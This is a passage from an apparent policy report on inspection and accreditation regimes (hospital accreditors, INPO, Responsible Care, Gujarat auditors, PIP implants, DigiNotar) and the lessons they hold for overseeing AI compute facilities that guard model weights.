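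State agencies still inspect accredited hospitals after serious complaints. This is a useful check because patients and nurses can often see bad care, but it catches only problems that somebody notices and reports. Complaints would be a much weaker check on a compute facility, where outsiders would rarely see that administrators had too much access to a model's weights.

### Inspection without notice

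Institutions know the dates of an AAALAC visit months ahead. CMS's policy is that accreditors should arrive at hospitals unannounced, so that they see conditions closer to those of an ordinary day. But in a memo to state agencies, CMS (2026) reports that some accreditors gave facilities advance notice or let them choose periods when they would not be inspected.

The new rule defines an unannounced survey as one for which the facility receives no notice of any kind. Accreditors must also schedule surveys so that facilities cannot predict them. This is difficult because surveys must take place at least every 36 months, so a hospital that has gone 33 months without one knows roughly when to expect it. An accreditor can solve this only by surveying some hospitals much earlier than required, which costs money.

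An unannounced inspection also stops being a surprise once the inspectors arrive. Staff can be more careful for the rest of the visit, so what inspectors see on the third day may not be typical. Evidence from before staff knew of the visit, such as last month's patient records, is harder to improve for the inspectors.

Accreditors' inspectors may also change their behaviour when CMS watches them. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best teams to observed inspections. In later pilot surveys it rarely saw the same inspectors twice, and it concluded that accreditors were not doing this. That is some evidence against hand-picked teams, but an ordinary team can still work more thoroughly in front of an observer.

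The rule requires observers to arrive without warning the accreditor. In the pilots, however, CMS told accreditors in advance so that the two teams could enter the hospital together and the observers could have experience similar to the inspectors'. CMS has not resolved this conflict and admits that it may have to use some discretion in enforcing the requirement.

### Accreditors that sell advice

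Some accreditors also sell consulting to the hospitals they inspect. A typical service is the mock survey, in which consultants simulate an inspection, write up the deficiencies and help the hospital correct them before the real inspectors come. This can make a hospital safer, but it also means that the accreditor has taken money to help a client pass an inspection the accreditor itself conducts, and that failing the client would embarrass its consultants.

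CMS began to investigate after an article in the *Wall Street Journal* raised the issue in September 2017. It asked for public comments in December 2018, proposed restrictions in February 2024 and made them final in June 2026. The restrictions on accreditors will take effect almost ten years after the article was published.

The final rule allows accreditors to sell this kind of consulting, with limits. An accreditor may not sell it to a new client before the first inspection, to an existing client in the 12 months before its next scheduled inspection, or to any client in response to a complaint the accreditor has received about that client. It may sell to a client during the 24 months after an inspection, which is two-thirds of a three-year cycle. It may also help a client fix serious problems that state inspectors have confirmed after a complaint.

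The consultants must work in a separate division or company with its own staff, and inspectors may not market consulting to the hospitals they accredit. An accreditor must tell CMS on request which facilities have bought consulting and when. If it breaks the restrictions, CMS can review the accreditor's programme or withdraw approval.

These measures address the most obvious conflict, in which an accreditor coaches a hospital shortly before inspecting it, but the accreditor still has an interest in keeping a client that buys two services. CMS points out that hospitals can hire independent consultants, who have no such conflict because they make no decisions about compliance. That is a good argument for banning accreditors from consulting altogether, at least in a new scheme with no existing consulting businesses to protect.

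The rule also bars an accreditor's owners, inspectors and other employees from taking part in inspecting a facility in which they have had an interest within the past two years. AAALAC can maintain its ten-year exclusion because it has a large pool of volunteers, but an accreditor of large AI training clusters might find even a two-year exclusion difficult.

Another provision will require accreditors to revoke the accreditation of any facility that CMS expels from Medicare over quality and safety, within five business days of CMS's notice. Some facilities have kept their accreditation after such an expulsion, according to a CMS fact sheet (2026). Accreditors will also have to include the text of the Medicare conditions in their standards as a minimum, although they can still add stricter requirements.

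The rule may change less in practice than its text suggests. ACHC, one of the nine accreditors the rule affects, wrote in *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) that it contained very little CMS had not already communicated. The rule does not apply to accreditors of clinical laboratories.

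## Nuclear power stations: inspection by the industry's own institute

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the federal rules was not enough, and told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects every commercial nuclear power station in the United States.

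The utilities also had a selfish reason to inspect each other. An accident at one company's plant could turn voters and the government against all of them, and the reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American industry from expanding for more than 30 years.

Unlike accredited hospitals, nuclear plants still get routine government inspections, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is also less independent of the companies it inspects than a hospital accreditor is meant to be. Its members elect a board of senior executives. At the time of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, the board had 12 chief executives and two presidents of utilities.

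### Visits, grades and premiums

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. The commission's figures date from about 2010, when INPO inspected each of 66 sites every 24 months with a team of about 20 people. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were on loan for a single inspection and could not work for the utility under inspection.

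The team spent two weeks analysing data from the site, two weeks at the site, and one or two weeks reviewing its findings and writing the report. Inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, watched the plant start up or shut down. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists.

INPO paid salaries that matched the industry's. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, almost $1 million per reactor, and utilities contributed according to how many reactors they owned.

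INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. It does not grant or withdraw a status based on its plant inspections, so they are not quite accreditation in the hospital sense. INPO does accredit the utilities' training programmes, in a separate review that also took place every 24 months.

At INPO's annual conference, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities privately and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40 to 50% got a 2, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. The conference still takes place, and the NRC's chair spoke there in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

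The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer that covers utilities for damage to their own plants, decontamination and lost power. Its staff could view the grades at INPO's office, and it charged highly graded sites less. No utility had tried to leave INPO, but one that did would have had to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

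NEIL's members have a direct financial interest in each other's safety. After heavy losses, NEIL can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, according to AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers.

### The regulator's own inspections

In 1990 two members of Congress asked whether the NRC was using INPO's inspections as a substitute for its own. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found no evidence that it was. Since August 1990 the NRC had required the inspectors it stations at each plant to read INPO's reports there, but they could not take copies or base regulatory action on them. They had to tell their superiors about any significant differences between INPO's findings and the NRC's, which gave the agency an easy check on both.

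But the NRC had relied on INPO to some extent before. In 1981 the NRC's teams of experienced inspectors examined how ten plants were managed. From 1982 the NRC cut these special inspections to a few a year because INPO was doing similar work. The inspections had also helped the NRC judge how effective INPO was.

### Peach Bottom: what INPO's pressure achieved

Peach Bottom is a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, then run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. Much of what outsiders know about INPO's role there comes from a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

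| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds that performance is declining and tells the company's top executives |
| December 1985 | INPO returns early and gives the plant a 5 |
| June 1986 | The NRC also criticises the plant's management |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC learns that operators sleep on duty and orders the plant to shut down |
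| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board committee |
| February 1988 | The company's president resigns |
| April 1989 | The NRC allows the plant to restart |

The oil spill commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's own account suggests otherwise. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management about the operators' conduct, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. An NRC staff paper, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), also traced the order to information the agency received that month.

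INPO had therefore known for more than two years that the plant was badly run, but had failed to get the company to fix it. The commission wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept running for 15 months after its first 5. The link to insurance did not solve the problem either, although NEIL had asked for INPO's evaluation reports as a condition of cover and the company had told INPO in November 1984 to supply them.

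INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. The company's recovery plan mostly blamed the operators. INPO convened a panel of five people from the industry, who told the company that its headquarters was responsible too. Executives at first refused to show INPO the company's internal investigation. An INPO manager later read the interviews from it, which included reports of paper-ball fights in the control room and of one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

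In his January 1988 letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, but apparently nobody at headquarters had. INPO also asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin resigned about three weeks later, according to testimony from the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

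The NRC later proposed a fine of $1.25 million, the largest in its history, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, 200 times as much, according to the paper's *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. INPO got results at Peach Bottom when the company was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart.

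### Davis-Besse: a hole that inspectors did not prevent

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. It went through more than six inches of carbon steel, leaving the reactor's pressure held back only by a thin stainless steel liner that was not designed to contain it. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the workers found the cavity by chance.

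Boric acid in the leaking cooling water had corroded the lid. An NRC team found that corrosion had been evident since at least 1998 and that the utility had missed several chances to identify it, Nuclear Engineering International reported. For example, boric acid and corrosion particles had clogged filters, and deposits had built up on the lid. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had failed to follow up adequately on relevant experience, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*.

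INPO probably inspected the plant two or three times between 1998 and 2002. As in the Envigo case, outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors missed the problem or saw warning signs and could not get the company to act. Later in 2002, INPO told utilities that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and that other plants might have the same problem. The public learned of this warning only because someone leaked it to the *New York Times*, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002).

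In the summer of 1984, a special NRC team examined how the Davis-Besse plant was managed but did not detect the potential for the equipment failures that later disabled a system supplying water to the plant. Having seen the limits of inspecting management, the NRC switched to inspections that examine one safety system in depth, including its hardware, as a sample of the rest. Inspectors of a compute facility could similarly check the firmware on a few servers as well as read the operator's procedures for updating it.

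### Responsible Care: a code without inspectors

The American chemical industry also tried to regulate itself after a disaster, but without outside inspections. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

Responsible Care had six codes with over 100 management practices between them, but companies set their own targets. For example, the pollution code required them to keep reducing waste without specifying by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to comply.

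*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the association's members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. The data included 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

King and Lenox first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of a fairly harmless solvent. They then estimated, for each branch of the industry and each year, how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions. King and Lenox averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from year to year.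 One version of the analysis also controlled for lasting differences between companies.

Researchers found no evidence that the chemical industry's Responsible Care program made its members improve faster. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to be members, perhaps partly because membership improved their image.

The study measured routine emissions and not accidents such as Bhopal, although some of the codes dealt with preparing for accidents. If members also helped their suppliers and customers to pollute less, comparing members with non-members would understate the benefit. But the study is much better evidence than the association's self-assessments, and it casts doubt on the oil spill commission's view that peer pressure had made Responsible Care a success.

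The industry later replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to an industry reply in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King describes later research with more favourable results, which found that participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. Outside verification may have helped, but several things changed at once.

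### Which conditions made the difference?

The evidence that INPO works is weaker than it looks, because every utility belonged to it and there is no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had for Responsible Care. American plants had fewer emergency shutdowns and exposed workers to less radiation after the 1980s, but the NRC and the utilities' own experience may explain much of that improvement.

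- **Few firms.** The heads of 26 utilities can meet in one room, and each can know which plants are doing badly. This is harder with 160 companies, and most chemical companies were not even members.
- **Shared consequences.** Chemical companies had these too. After Bhopal, as Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* explains, they all faced the threat of financial losses and more regulation. A shared reputation is therefore not enough, although NEIL gives utilities a more direct stake in each other's accidents.
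- **A regulator.** The NRC can shut a plant, and INPO tells it about serious problems at particular plants. The chemical association had no inspectors' findings to pass on.
- **A sanction that costs money.** A poor INPO grade raises a utility's insurance premium. A chemical company that did little about the codes mainly risked embarrassment.

Comparing two industries that differ in so many ways can't show which condition mattered most, but Peach Bottom gives some indication. The industry was small, one accident would have hurt every company in it, and the insurer had access to INPO's reports, yet the company did not change enough until the NRC shut the plant. This is one case, and it may make INPO look less effective than it is, because the public would probably never hear about other utilities that fixed their plants after a bad grade.

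An industry inspectorate seems to need a regulator that can stop operations. This would be a problem for compute facilities and for the proposed industry body for frontier AI. Only a few companies run the largest training clusters, but no American agency licenses those clusters as the NRC licenses reactors. Insurers or large customers could apply some of the pressure, if losing cover or contracts would cost an operator more than fixing the problems inspectors find.

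### What secrecy buys and what it costs

INPO told GAO that publishing its reports would make plant staff less candid and utilities more defensive. It looks for shortcomings against a standard well above the legal minimum, so a published report could make a safe plant look dangerous. Utilities might then aim only for the legal minimum. These arguments are plausible, but Philadelphia Electric's executives were defensive for years even though INPO's criticism was private.

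Secrecy also reduced what the NRC told the public. The agency publishes notices about safety problems that could affect several plants, and issued about 90 a year around 1990. Over two years, it decided not to issue about 12 others because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One would have covered faulty settings on relief valves at three plants. Utilities' reports of individual events were still public, but outsiders could not see that the NRC thought a problem might be widespread. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices even when INPO had already sent a warning.

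INPO's secrecy is less complete than AAALAC's, because INPO tells rival chief executives each plant's grade, lets the insurer see it, and lets the NRC's inspectors read its reports. People who can put pressure on a bad plant therefore know about it, but the people who live nearby do not. In 1986, Peach Bottom's neighbours could not look up the plant's grade, which was INPO's lowest. A scheme for compute facilities could publish the grades and keep the detailed findings private, although operators would then have more reason to hide problems from inspectors.

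## Factories, food and implants: when the inspected firm pays the inspector

American nuclear utilities cannot choose a more lenient inspector, because they jointly fund INPO, which inspects them all. More often, the inspected firm chooses and pays its inspector. An inspector who fails a client may then lose that client, and one known for leniency may attract more.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

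As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

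Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose 233 for new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

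- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges went back unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

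Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of readings for particles in chimney gas at those plants were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors had reported 73% of readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. An auditor who invents a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because it is legal but not low enough to look suspicious.

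Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

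The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over a limit, but in more than 70% where it exceeded the limit tenfold. As at Peach Bottom, honest inspection seems to have changed behaviour mainly where a regulator was likely to act on the findings.

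### Why nobody knows which part worked

Every plant under the new rules received all the changes together, so comparing the two groups gives only the combined effect. To isolate the effect of random assignment, for example, the researchers would have needed a group of plants with randomly assigned auditors and no other change, and more groups for the other parts. They judged 473 plants too few for that.

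Some parts might also have no effect on their own. Without re-measurement, an auditor can take a higher fee and do no better work. Even with re-measurement, an auditor who depends on the plant for next year's contract has a reason to stay lenient.

Pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year after the rest. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the pay had a separate effect, but caution that the evidence is not experimental. They also reassigned auditors at the start of that year, and the number of audit firms under the new rules rose from 18 to 27, so the pay may not explain the whole jump.

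The experiment also did not test whether factories would tolerate a compulsory levy to pay auditors they had not chosen, because the central fund held money that the researchers had raised for the study.

### Jensen Farms: 96% shortly before an outbreak

Jensen Farms packed cantaloupes in Colorado. Its distributor wanted an audit, so the farm hired Primus Labs, which subcontracted the work to Bio Food Safety, according to Food Engineering.

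- **August 2010:** Bio Food Safety's president gives the packing plant 95%, a "superior" rating, despite several major and minor deficiencies, as CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* recounts. The farm is washing its melons in chlorinated water.
- **2011:** The farm installs machinery that was previously used on potatoes and is hard to clean. It also stops chlorinating the water.
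- **25 July 2011:** A different auditor from Bio Food Safety gives the plant 96%. The first report of illness follows within days.
- **January 2012:** Investigators for a committee of the US House of Representatives publish their report on the outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection. It made 146 people ill in 28 states and killed 30 of them, according to Meat+Poultry.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) named the new equipment and the unchlorinated water as two probable causes. In *The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak*, Marler writes that the auditor had looked at much of the equipment and many of the procedures that the FDA later criticised, and had marked them as in "total compliance". Marler is a plaintiffs' lawyer, but he also reports the auditing companies' defence that they carry out only the type of audit the client requests.

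That defence describes the problem accurately. The FDA had published guidance for packing plants but had no binding rules for cantaloupes, and it did not regulate private auditors. AP's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012) reported that the congressional investigators found the auditors had largely ignored the guidance. Yet Just Food reported that FDA officials thought the farm could have prevented the outbreak by following the guidance. Retailers who relied on the "superior" rating probably assumed it covered the main ways a melon can become dangerous.

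A percentage score can also hide one lethal fault among dozens of good answers. AAALAC's system is better in this respect because a single mandatory item is enough to hold up full accreditation.

### PIP: 20,000 implants and no gel

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. To sell them in Europe, it needed the approval of a *notified body*, a company that a government has designated to check manufacturers under European law. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to assess its quality system and examine the implants' design file. TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

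The dates below come from the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment by France's highest civil court.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1997 | TÜV approves PIP's quality system |
| October 2002 | PIP starts using a silicone gel that is not in its approved file |
| March 2004 | TÜV certifies the implants' design |
| 2004 | PIP buys none of the authorised gel but makes about 20,000 implants |
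| 24–26 November 2004 | TÜV audits PIP |
| May 2009 | TÜV issues a second design certificate |
| 16–17 March 2010 | The French medical products regulator inspects PIP and finds the unauthorised gel |
| 30 March 2010 | PIP goes into liquidation |

TÜV made 13 checks at PIP's premises between 1997 and January 2010 without reporting a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. PIP sold almost a million defective implants, and more than 18,000 French women had theirs removed.

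PIP deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from its computer records, and its staff hid the gel only once they knew an audit was coming. But PIP did not falsify its records of the authorised gel. An auditor who compared those records with the number of implants would have seen that PIP must be filling them with something else, and the authorised supplier could have confirmed it.

TÜV argued that this comparison was harder than it sounds. Auditors would have had to pick out one gel from a long list of raw materials, work out how much each product needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV thought only a suspicious auditor would have reason to do this, and claimed that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other manufacturers' until late 2009. TÜV's argument is fair for most discrepancies, but a whole year without any purchases should have been hard to miss.

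### Who pays when the certifier misses a fraud

The manufacturer was insolvent, so patients sued the certifier, TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, brought her case in Germany, where the judges asked the European Court of Justice what European law required of TÜV. The European Court of Justice (2017) decided that a notified body such as TÜV has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties.

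The court also confirmed that a notified body's role is to protect the people who receive the device. But it left national courts to decide whether those people can claim damages from the notified body (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, so hundreds of women had to pay back their damages. The Cour de cassation overturned that judgment in 2018. In a separate case in February 2021, the Aix court found TÜV liable to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). TÜV objected that a court in Versailles had reached the opposite conclusion a month earlier.

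In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties. TÜV's auditors admitted checking the purchasing department, so the missing gel should have prompted an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud. The court sent the question of damages to another appeal court, in Lyon, because the Aix judges had contradicted themselves. They had held TÜV responsible for implants made from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and they thought TÜV should have detected it in November 2004.

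In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, EFE reported. The women's lawyer expects more such judgments over the next two years. Before the January ruling, French courts had awarded victims only advances on their compensation.

### Dependence, narrow scope and concealment

The inspected firm hired the inspector in all three cases, but this explains some of the failures much better than others.

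Dependence on the client most plausibly explains the result in Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported more honestly once plants could no longer choose or pay them. Re-measurement changed at the same time, so even this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of dependence. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

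The main problem at Jensen Farms was the audit's scope. A randomly assigned auditor using the same checklist would probably have given a similar score. An unannounced visit would not have helped much either, because the farm was not hiding its machinery. The fee may have weakened the checklist before the audit began, if companies that sell audits to farms avoid writing checklists that farms would fail.

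PIP deliberately concealed its fraud, but the fraud went undetected for so long because the auditors announced their visits and did not test the implants. The French courts found that TÜV had not been vigilant enough. They did not find that it had gone easy on a paying client, so a different way of paying TÜV might have changed little.

Inspections of compute facilities could fail in any of these ways even if the inspectors were honest. For example, an accreditor with no financial tie to the operator could still certify a site where model weights are easy to steal, if the standard didn't cover the management plane.

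### The remedies and their problems

If an overseer assigns the inspector, the facility cannot reward leniency with another contract. The evidence for assignment is good, but the Gujarat experiment tested it only as part of a package of reforms. Assignment also requires several competent inspectors to choose from, and these may be hard to find for large AI training clusters. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning inspectors for more than one year where they need time to understand a client, as financial auditors do.

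The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows that an industry can sustain a pooled fund for inspections for decades. But INPO's members also elect its board, so pooling fees doesn't make an inspector independent of the industry. Someone also has to set the fee. If it is too low, inspectors will skip work, and if it is fixed, they have no reason to find cheaper ways to do the work well. In a sector with very few large operators, each would contribute enough to have some influence over the fund.

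**Rotation.** Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same plant when they were falsifying 29% of readings. Nobody measured how bad reporting would have been without the limit, so this does not prove that rotation is useless. But the plant still chose each new auditor, so auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. Before the reforms of 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission recommended compulsory rotation for the auditors of listed companies, but it was not adopted. Rotation discards what the old team has learned, and at a compute facility it would also increase the number of outsiders who know how the operator protects the model weights.

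Re-inspection may improve inspectors' work even at sites that nobody re-inspects. In Gujarat, auditors seemed to report more accurately at plants under the old rules once another of their clients there had been re-measured, although the researchers call this evidence tentative. They estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but stress that these figures are far from definitive. Re-inspection works best for things that two teams can measure in the same way, and less well where the standard calls for judgement, as in hospitals. Over more than two years, the second team might also start colluding with the first.

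The best evidence for unannounced visits is PIP, whose staff hid the gel only when they had warning. These visits are unpopular with some of the people who have to plan or pay for them. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that a planned reform of European medical device law would largely abolish unannounced audits. TÜV-Verband is not impartial, because it is a trade association for certifiers, who earn money from audits.

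**Liability.** In principle, a certifier that must pay damages for what it misses has a reason to address all three causes itself. The PIP judgments are evidence that courts can make certifiers pay, but not that certifiers became more careful as a result. Almost 16 years passed between the discovery of the fraud and the Toulon awards, and a delay that long probably weakens the influence of possible damages on a certifier's next audit. Certifiers may also respond to liability by raising prices, leaving the market or writing narrower contracts.

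The European court's test could also discourage thorough inspections. A certifier's duty to investigate grows when it has evidence of a problem, so a certifier worried about lawsuits might prefer to open fewer records. An overseer could prevent this by specifying the records that every inspection must cover.

Liability would probably be weaker still for compute facilities. A woman with a PIP implant knew what had harmed her and who had certified it. If someone steals a model's weights and uses them to hurt people years later, the victims may never learn which facility the weights came from, let alone who accredited it.

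## Web certificate authorities: audits of organisations that guard digital keys

A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. Its most valuable asset is a secret number, so it resembles an AI compute facility more closely than a hospital or a nuclear plant does.

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The bank has two linked numbers, a *private key* that it keeps secret and a *public key* that it gives to everyone. Only the private key can produce a digital signature that the public key verifies. But an impostor can also make a pair of keys and claim to be the bank, so the bank asks a certificate authority to check that it controls its web address and to issue a *certificate*, a file that ties the address to the bank's public key. The authority signs the certificate with its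 own private key. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities and accept certificates that any of them has signed.

In 2011 a browser's list included about 600 certificate authorities, and any of them could vouch for any website, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Someone who steals one authority's signing key can therefore impersonate any bank or email service, even one that has never dealt with that authority. The thief also has to divert users' traffic, for example at their internet provider, but the users' browsers will then show no warning.

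A signing key and a model's weights are both data that a thief can copy while leaving the originals in place. Both also have to stay in use, because an authority's software needs the key to sign certificates and a serving facility needs the weights to answer every request. Authorities keep their keys in guarded rooms, inside *hardware security modules*, which sign on request without revealing the key. Weights are far larger and need many processors to run, so an operator can't simply lock them in such a device.

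Authorities and browser makers write the practice standard together in the CA/Browser Forum. Private auditors check each authority every year under one of two schemes, WebTrust or the standards of ETSI, a European standards body. Authorities create their most important keys in a scripted ceremony in front of witnesses, because nobody can tell afterwards whether someone copied them. Browser makers enforce the rules by removing an authority from their lists, which makes its certificates almost useless to websites.

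### DigiNotar: a break-in behind a locked door

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that served private websites and the Dutch government. The fullest account of its collapse is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), by the security firm Fox-IT, which examined DigiNotar's systems for the government.

DigiNotar kept the servers that issued its certificates in a heavily secured room, on a part of the network that had no direct connection to the internet, but the firewall allowed many exceptions. On 17 June 2011 an intruder got into the company's public web servers, moved from there to office computers, and by 1 July had reached the secured room's network. The intruder eventually controlled all eight certificate servers without physically entering the room.

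The intruder could sign false certificates without copying DigiNotar's keys, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues do not report that any were copied. Staff activated the keys with smartcards, and DigiNotar could provide almost no records of when they had done so. But some servers were signing routine lists automatically, which required an active key. Anyone who controlled those servers could have the security module sign false certificates too. Similarly, an intruder who controlled an AI facility's management plane might use a model freely without copying its weights.

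The first false certificate dates from 10 July. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531, but there may have been more, because DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the breached servers and someone had tampered with the logs.

DigiNotar had an automated check that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the check was broken until 19 July. Once working again, it found certificates that did not match the records. A similar comparison could have exposed the fraud at PIP. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find, hired an outside security firm and thought by the end of July that it had contained the problem. It did not tell its auditor or the government.

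DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's websites. From 4 August, someone used it on a large scale to intercept traffic to Google. Browsers often ask an authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server received queries about this certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of victims is uncertain, since several people can share an address and some browsers don't send queries. The attackers could probably read people's Gmail and use it to reset their passwords elsewhere. ENISA mentions a security researcher's claim that activists died because of the delay in reporting the break-in, but does not confirm it.

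The queries had been arriving for more than three weeks when a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning on a Google support forum on 28 August. He was using Chrome, which made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. A false certificate for almost any other site might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### What the auditors had looked at

PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's management system met two ETSI standards. The certificate was valid for three years from November 2010, with yearly surveillance audits. The last audit report came out in March 2011, three months before the intrusion, according to *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review by the Dutch government's audit service (Dirkx, 2012). Yet Fox-IT found weak administrator passwords, insufficient logging and no antivirus protection.

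DigiNotar formally had several layers of oversight. The Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited the auditor, in ISO's sense of the word, and the telecoms regulator, OPTA, relied on the auditor's certificate. *Evaluatie PKI* (IJzinga and Vlug, 2012), an evaluation for the government by the consultancy Logica, found that until 2011 OPTA had only 0.3 of a full-time post for this work and lacked deep technical expertise. OPTA collected audit reports once a year, around August, and had not yet asked for the March report when the scandal broke.

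IJzinga and Vlug identified several weaknesses in the audits themselves:

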